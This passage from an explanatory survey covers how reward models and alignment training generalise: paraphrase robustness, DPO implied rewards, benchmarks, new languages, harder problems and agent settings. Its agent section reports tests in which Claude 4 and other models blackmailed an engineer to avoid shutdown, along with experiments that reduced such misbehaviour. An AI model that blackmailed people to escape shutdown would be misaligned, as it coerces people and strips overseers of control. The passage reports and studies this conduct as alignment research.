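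Rewording the prompts also changed the rankings. The most accurate dedicated reward model put the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank the answers, was about as accurate but gave the same order 16% of the time. The measure is strict because swapping two unsuitable answers counts as a change. The benchmark covers only style, and no person wrote the prompts or the answers.

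*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered existing test pairs in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos. In the original mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had been relying partly on layout.

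They then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. With s as the rating in the training data and y′ as a paraphrase of answer y, the loss is

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

The table compares this reward model's accuracy with that of one trained without the second term.

| Test pairs | Ordinary, original wording | Ordinary, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original wording | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
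|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training the reward model on paraphrases lowered its accuracy on the original pairs but raised it on altered ones, except in safety, which the training data did not specifically cover. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of change the model was trained on. Outputs selected by the new reward model, or generated by models trained with it, also beat those obtained with the ordinary reward model, with win rates of up to 59%, but the judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases.

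### The reward implied by DPO

The reward implied by DPO is less reliable on unfamiliar data than a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues compared the two on three base models and found that the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of tests on unfamiliar data, but in only 52% of tests on familiar data. The implied reward did worse both when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news, and when only the source of the answers changed. On Zhou and Li's pairs, a reward model from the Tülu 3 family was right 62.7% of the time. The implied reward of its DPO counterpart was right 55.4% of the time, not far above the 50% that a model could get by ignoring the prompt.

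One possible reason is that the implied reward adds up changes in the probability of each token. Training makes the words of the preferred answers more likely, but it may do little for an equally good answer in different words. This matters most when a developer uses the implied reward to label new answers. The DPO model itself may still write well on unfamiliar prompts, since writing a good answer doesn't require scoring other answers.

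### From a benchmark score to a trained model

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a bad choice for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer out of four, using mostly unpublished prompts from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which has them choose between two answers. Part of the drop is expected because there are three wrong answers to beat instead of one. A reward model that wins 95% of its pairwise comparisons would beat all three only 86% of the time, if its errors were independent.

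Scores on the new benchmark predicted well how useful a reward model would be for best-of-N sampling. When 113 reward models were used to choose among 16 answers from the same SFT model, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on other tests was 0.87. In reinforcement learning, the benchmark only helped to rule out weak reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models, provided they shared their origins with the model being trained. The trained model performed much worse when the reward model came from a different post-trained model or had been trained on different prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then brought no improvement.

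The mismatch could be slight. In one case, both models came from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differed only in later training. Best-of-N may be less affected because the reward model scores only answers that the starting model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning moves towards answers on which nobody has checked the reward model. The original RewardBench had the same weakness as *RewardBench 2*. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original benchmark went with worse results after RLHF.

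Fixed benchmarks also cover only the prompts their creators thought to include. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing on a large pool of unlabelled prompts and asking a judge to settle selected disagreements between reward models. This method needs far fewer labels and still found systematic failures.

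### New languages

Preferences carry over between languages better than LeVine and colleagues' results might suggest. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on people's ratings of summaries in six languages, including English, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each reward model to improve summaries in the other five languages, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and ran a smaller experiment on dialogue. Human judges preferred the improved outputs to the SFT model's, in some cases more than 70% of the time. With best-of-N and a language model as judge, the average win rate for summaries across all 30 pairs of languages was 58.8%. Translating the ratings first and training a new reward model on them gave 57.5%.

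A reward model trained in a different language from the language model sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language, and the team suspects that this is because of overoptimisation. A Spanish reward model may score certain Spanish words too highly, and a Spanish language model can learn to exploit this, but it will rarely produce the English words that an English reward model scores too highly. The direct evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained almost as much of the variation in a reward model's scores in other languages (63%) as in its own (65%).

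Neither the similarity of the two languages nor the reward model's accuracy in the new language reliably predicted which pairs of languages would work well. The multilingual base models had learned from plenty of text in all of these languages, so the results may not hold for languages with little written text.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with others trained on machine translations of the same pairs. They tested both kinds in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, using two base models. The English reward model had the higher average accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. On Chinese chat, it was less accurate by 14.0 points with one base model and 11.1 with the other, but its average was still higher, mainly because it was much better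 on reasoning. Translation errors may also have lowered the accuracy of the models trained on translated pairs.

The team then used the reward models to label a 7-billion-parameter model's answers in each language and trained the model on those labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points (in Spanish) and worked at least as well as labels from the native reward models.

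Reward model accuracy still falls when the language changes. One public reward model scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. The test questions were translated from English, so the results don't measure whether an English reward model's scores match what Korean speakers consider polite.

### Harder problems

If evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, a reward model trained on easy problems might help a language model solve hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3, for which they had worked solutions, and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems that nobody could mark. The reward models judged each step of a solution, the final answer, or both.

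The team had the language model write many solutions to each problem, then took a vote in which each solution counted towards its final answer in proportion to its reward-model score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five difficulty levels. A plain majority vote among 256 solutions from models fine-tuned on the easy problems gave at most 46.0%. The team also found that weighting the vote clearly helped when the number of solutions was equal, especially on the hard levels.

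The reward models also worked in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the better of two SFT models that had learned from solutions at every level. In some cases, this training also beat reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers at every level. Unlike a score for the final answer alone, scores for each step show where a solution went wrong.

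The experiment is still useful evidence about transfer, although current models solve these problems easily. A hard competition problem often consists of more steps of a familiar kind, so a reward model that can check a line of algebra in an easy solution can check one in a hard solution too. There is less reason to expect such transfer for a long legal opinion, whose faults may lie in how the parts fit together. The labels also marked whether steps and answers were correct, not which of two answers people preferred, so the reward model had no learned bias towards confidence or flattery to carry over.

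### From chat to acting as an agent

Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over when a model works as an agent, reading files, sending messages and running programs over many steps, often with nobody watching. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional companies and found that they sometimes chose serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other developers' models did the same.

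*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF without tool use. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. The team thinks that in the agent tests, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scenario like a story about a rogue AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

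The team considered whether later training had taught the misconduct directly, but thinks this unlikely because misconduct became less common during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model. This is the developer's account of its own models, and the evidence for the missing-data explanation comes mostly from the effects of adding data.

In one such experiment, the team took chat exercises with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. When the team mixed these exercises into reinforcement learning, behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly faster. Making the format more like agent work seems to help even when the task is a conversation. But the team changed the tools and the instructions together, so the improvement may have come from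 greater variety.

Anthropic's team concluded that the preference model it used for RLHF was also unreliable for identifying good behaviour in agent tasks involving temptation. The team generated examples of an agent in these situations to use as training data. Selecting examples by the preference model's score worked worse than asking a language model whether the agent had behaved properly. More reinforcement learning against the preference model would therefore have been an unreliable remedy, even with agent tasks included.

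### Good behaviour tied to a label

A model can also fail in a new setting when the reward is perfectly accurate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses small models to show how. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues put the label A or B in front of multiple-choice science questions and used SFT to teach a 1-billion-parameter model two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The 1,500 training examples came from 375 questions, each used with both labels and both characters. After SFT, the model responded as each character about half the time.

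The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. The model still had the knowledge but had learned always to answer as Alice.

The arithmetic is simple. If the model answers as Alice with probability w, and each character gets 60% of its own questions right, then

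accuracy on A = 0.6 × w and accuracy on B = 0.6 × (1 − w)

Raising w from 0.5 to 1 doubles accuracy on A from 30% to 60% and reduces accuracy on B to zero. The accuracies on A are close to those the team got in a preliminary test that sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one. A KL penalty would do little to prevent the change, because going from Alice half the time to Alice every time produces a KL of only log 2, or about 0.7.

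A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each answering questions with three of the labels. After reinforcement learning on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of questions with those labels correctly and none of the others. In a third version, the labels were years, and each character refused questions dated after its own cut-off. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 made the model answer questions from each year in turn. It never answered questions from 2027, but this was built into the design, since no character answered them.

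The experiments show that this kind of failure is possible but not that it is common. The team planted the characters deliberately and rewarded answers using an automatic check, so this was not RLHF. The pattern held in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the team replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. If something similar happens in ordinary training, a better reward model will not fix it, because the reward model never scores answers to the kind of question missing from the training prompts. Only a broader range of prompts would expose the refusals.

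### Teaching reasons

No developer can train on every situation an agent will meet, so it would help if a model could learn principles and apply them to new cases. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Claude Sonnet 4 to resist temptation. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an agent doing nothing wrong in a very similar situation, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

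For a second set, the team gave the model that generated the examples instructions such as to be honest or to think carefully about its role, then removed these instructions before training. The agent in these examples still did nothing wrong, but it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Training on the best version of this set cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples was not the reason. The explanations may not account for all of the improvement, since the instructions could also have made the agent's conduct better in other ways.

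The team then trained the model on examples less like the agent tests, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer without taking any action itself. With 3 million tokens of these examples, the model did as well in the agent tests as with about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled them, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. So training on chat can improve behaviour in agent tasks, at least when the conversations are about the right kind of problem. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19%.

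Training on near-copies of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

These methods differ from RLHF in what the model learns from. Most of the experiments used SFT on text that Claude had written, not on people's comparisons of answers. The team says the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. RLHF's comparisons come without reasons, so the model can learn to favour any feature the preferred answers share.

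Another experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog shows that the stated reason for a behaviour can change how a model generalises it. Researchers first trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model extended the preferences to new cases in line with the explanation in its documents.

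Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents describing Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate run, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The team does not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.
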